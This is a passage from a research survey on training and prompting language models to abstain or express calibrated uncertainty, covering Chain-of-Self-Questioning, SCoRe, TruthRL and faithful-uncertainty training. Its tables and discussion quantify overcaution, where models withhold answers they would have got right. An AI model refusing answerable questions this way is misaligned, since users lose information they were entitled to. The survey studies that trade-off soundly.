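Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, moves the decision to before the model writes an answer. The method, Chain-of-Self-Questioning, has three steps:

1. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. It rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1.
3. If the average reaches a threshold, it answers using the pieces it has accepted. Otherwise it abstains.

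For the theatre question, a model might give scores of 1.0 for which theatre the user means, 0.9 for its location and 0.2 for its opening year. The average is 0.7, so the model would abstain at a threshold of 0.9 but answer at 0.7, despite the low score for the year. One variant avoids this by averaging only the scores for information the answer requires.

Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. When the models reasoned step by step and could not abstain, they answered 13.1% of the questions wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, the main version answered 8.9% wrong and abstained on about 12%. Abstaining on the same number at random would have left about 11.5% wrong, so the models had some ability to recognize their errors.

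The threshold gives less control than it seems to. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and the share changed substantially only at 0.9. The models' self-ratings were apparently high on most questions. Like I-CALM, this procedure adds no facts and relies on confidence that the model can already express. It requires three prompts per answer.

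### Training for correction and abstention

Prompts can only draw on what a model already does, so researchers have also used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn higher rewards more likely. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that trains a model on its own first and second attempts. The first phase of training makes the model less likely to settle into a single habit, and the second adds a bonus for successful corrections.

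On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% before training, and changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Much of the improvement came from keeping right answers. The results show better judgement about when to change an answer and some skill at fixing reasoning. They don't show that training can supply a missing fact, because the test used maths problems.

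#### Learning to admit ignorance

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, trained models to abstain without using an answer key. They had a model answer a set of questions and found the lowest token probability in each answer. They trained the model to say it didn't know when that probability was very low and to keep its answer when it was high. They also trained it to respond consistently when asked whether it knew the answer, what the answer was, and whether it was sure.

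Before training, Llama 2 7B answered every question. Afterwards it gave 71% of the PopQA answers it had previously got right, and avoided a false answer on 83% of the questions it had got wrong. On Natural Questions it kept only 56% of its right answers. A fixed cut-off on token probabilities did about as well on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, but worse on the other two tests. So training mainly taught the model to put into words a signal it already had, and made that signal work better on new kinds of question.

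In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes several responses, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose the model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all four responses score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With TruthRL's reward, the abstention scores 0 against an average of −0.75, so it becomes more likely. If the three answers are right instead, the average is 0.75 and the abstention becomes less likely.

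The researchers trained two models on one dataset and tested them on four. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions:

| Model and source | Before training: right, wrong | Reward without credit for abstaining: right, wrong | TruthRL: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, memory | 32.1, 53.1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 31.0, 20.5 |
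| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.7, 54.1 | 52.2, 47.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, memory | 22.7, 61.4 | 28.6, 70.6 | 18.6, 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | 38.6, 46.5 | 47.9, 50.1 | 37.6, 14.6 |

After training, Llama gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions when answering from memory. Of the answers it gave, 60% were right, up from 38%. If it had simply declined questions at random, that share would have stayed the same. The number of right answers from memory didn't rise, so training hadn't expanded what Llama could answer correctly from memory, though it did learn to make better use of documents.

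The TruthRL version of Llama probably abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly, because Llama gave 5.7 more right answers per 100 questions from memory when training gave no credit for abstaining. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that TruthRL models abstain only when they lack knowledge is therefore too strong. They also cite a set of very hard questions on which TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, but they selected questions that almost no method could answer, where abstaining is nearly always correct. They didn't compare TruthRL with a confidence cut-off on the untrained model, so TruthRL may have learned to act on a signal that the untrained model already had.

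### Right answers lost to abstention

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they withhold right answers. A user who needs a fact gains nothing from "I don't know" if the model would have given the right one. The published results allow a rough comparison of this cost with the errors that each method prevented, per 100 questions:

| Method | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers avoided | Avoided per right answer withheld | Same ratio if abstaining at random |
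|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-CALM, GPT-5 mini | 8.6 | 35.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| I-CALM, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.6 | 22.8 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| I-CALM, Llama 3 8B | 5.3 | 50.1 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Chain-of-Self-Questioning, eleven models | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B from memory | 5.7 | 42.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 |

The TruthRL row compares two separately trained models, so it is less exact than the others. Every method in the table did roughly three to four times better than random abstention. About 69% of Chain-of-Self-Questioning's abstentions withheld a right answer, by far the highest share in the table, mainly because its models already got 87% of the questions right and had few errors to catch.

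Whether such a trade is worthwhile again depends on the payoffs. Under I-CALM's payoffs, withholding a right answer loses 0.6 points and withholding a wrong one gains 1.4, so a method must avoid at least 0.43 wrong answers for each right one it withholds. Chain-of-Self-Questioning barely meets this threshold. If abstaining earned nothing, the threshold would be 1, and models using Chain-of-Self-Questioning would have scored higher by answering everything. The other methods easily exceed both thresholds.

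As a model abstains more, it also loses more right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with different rewards for abstaining and tested it with documents on CRAG, the dataset it was trained on. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it to 0.5 removed 3.6 more wrong answers but 6.1 more right ones. The errors that are easiest to detect go first, and after that the model increasingly withholds answers that are more likely right than wrong.

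### Wording that matches the uncertainty

Qualifying an answer can avoid some of this loss, because the reader still gets the information. Yona and colleagues propose that developers count only confident errors as hallucinations. A model would then aim for what they call faithful uncertainty, where the wording of each answer matches the model's internal uncertainty about it. The model would say "I am confident" if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and "I am uncertain" if it might well give a different one.

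If a model gives 1931 in four of ten attempts at the theatre question and other years in the rest, it could write, "It may have opened in 1931, but I'm not sure." If a check then produced 1928, a faithful revision would be worded no more confidently than the draft. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer wouldn't meet the standard, because readers couldn't tell the guesses from the facts.

Yona and colleagues argue that this goal is more achievable than removing all errors, since it only requires a model to estimate its confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is true. For the same reason, pursuing this goal can't correct falsehoods that the model has learned firmly. They call these "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed through better training data and more knowledge.

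#### Training for faithful wording

By default, models don't match their stated confidence to their internal confidence well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train them to do this in two stages. In the first, the model writes several responses to a question and gives every sentence a confidence score. They estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence from how consistently its other responses agree with that sentence. The reward is higher when the score matches this estimate, and smaller parts of the reward help preserve accuracy, ordinary calibration and the required format.

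The model also has to predict how faithful its own scores are. If *F* is the share of sentences whose scores are close enough to the internal estimate, and *P* is the model's prediction of that share, then

*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *F*)²

For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*. Suppose three out of four scores are faithful, so *F* is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.95 gets a *Z* of 0.96, and one that predicts 0.25 gets 0.75. Training therefore favours responses whose quality the model predicted more accurately, but only when their faithfulness is above average.

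In the second stage, another language model turns the scores into words. It might change a score of 0.4 into "possibly", and it can adapt the phrasing to the reader without training the first model further.

Liu and colleagues report that their method, after training on a single dataset, achieved better faithfulness than earlier methods across ten tasks without losing accuracy. In the best case, the added self-prediction improved results by 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The method doesn't change which facts the model knows, but it improves the model's reports of how settled its answers are. People judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness preferred its wording to that of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. That comparison doesn't measure whether readers became less likely to believe the false answers.
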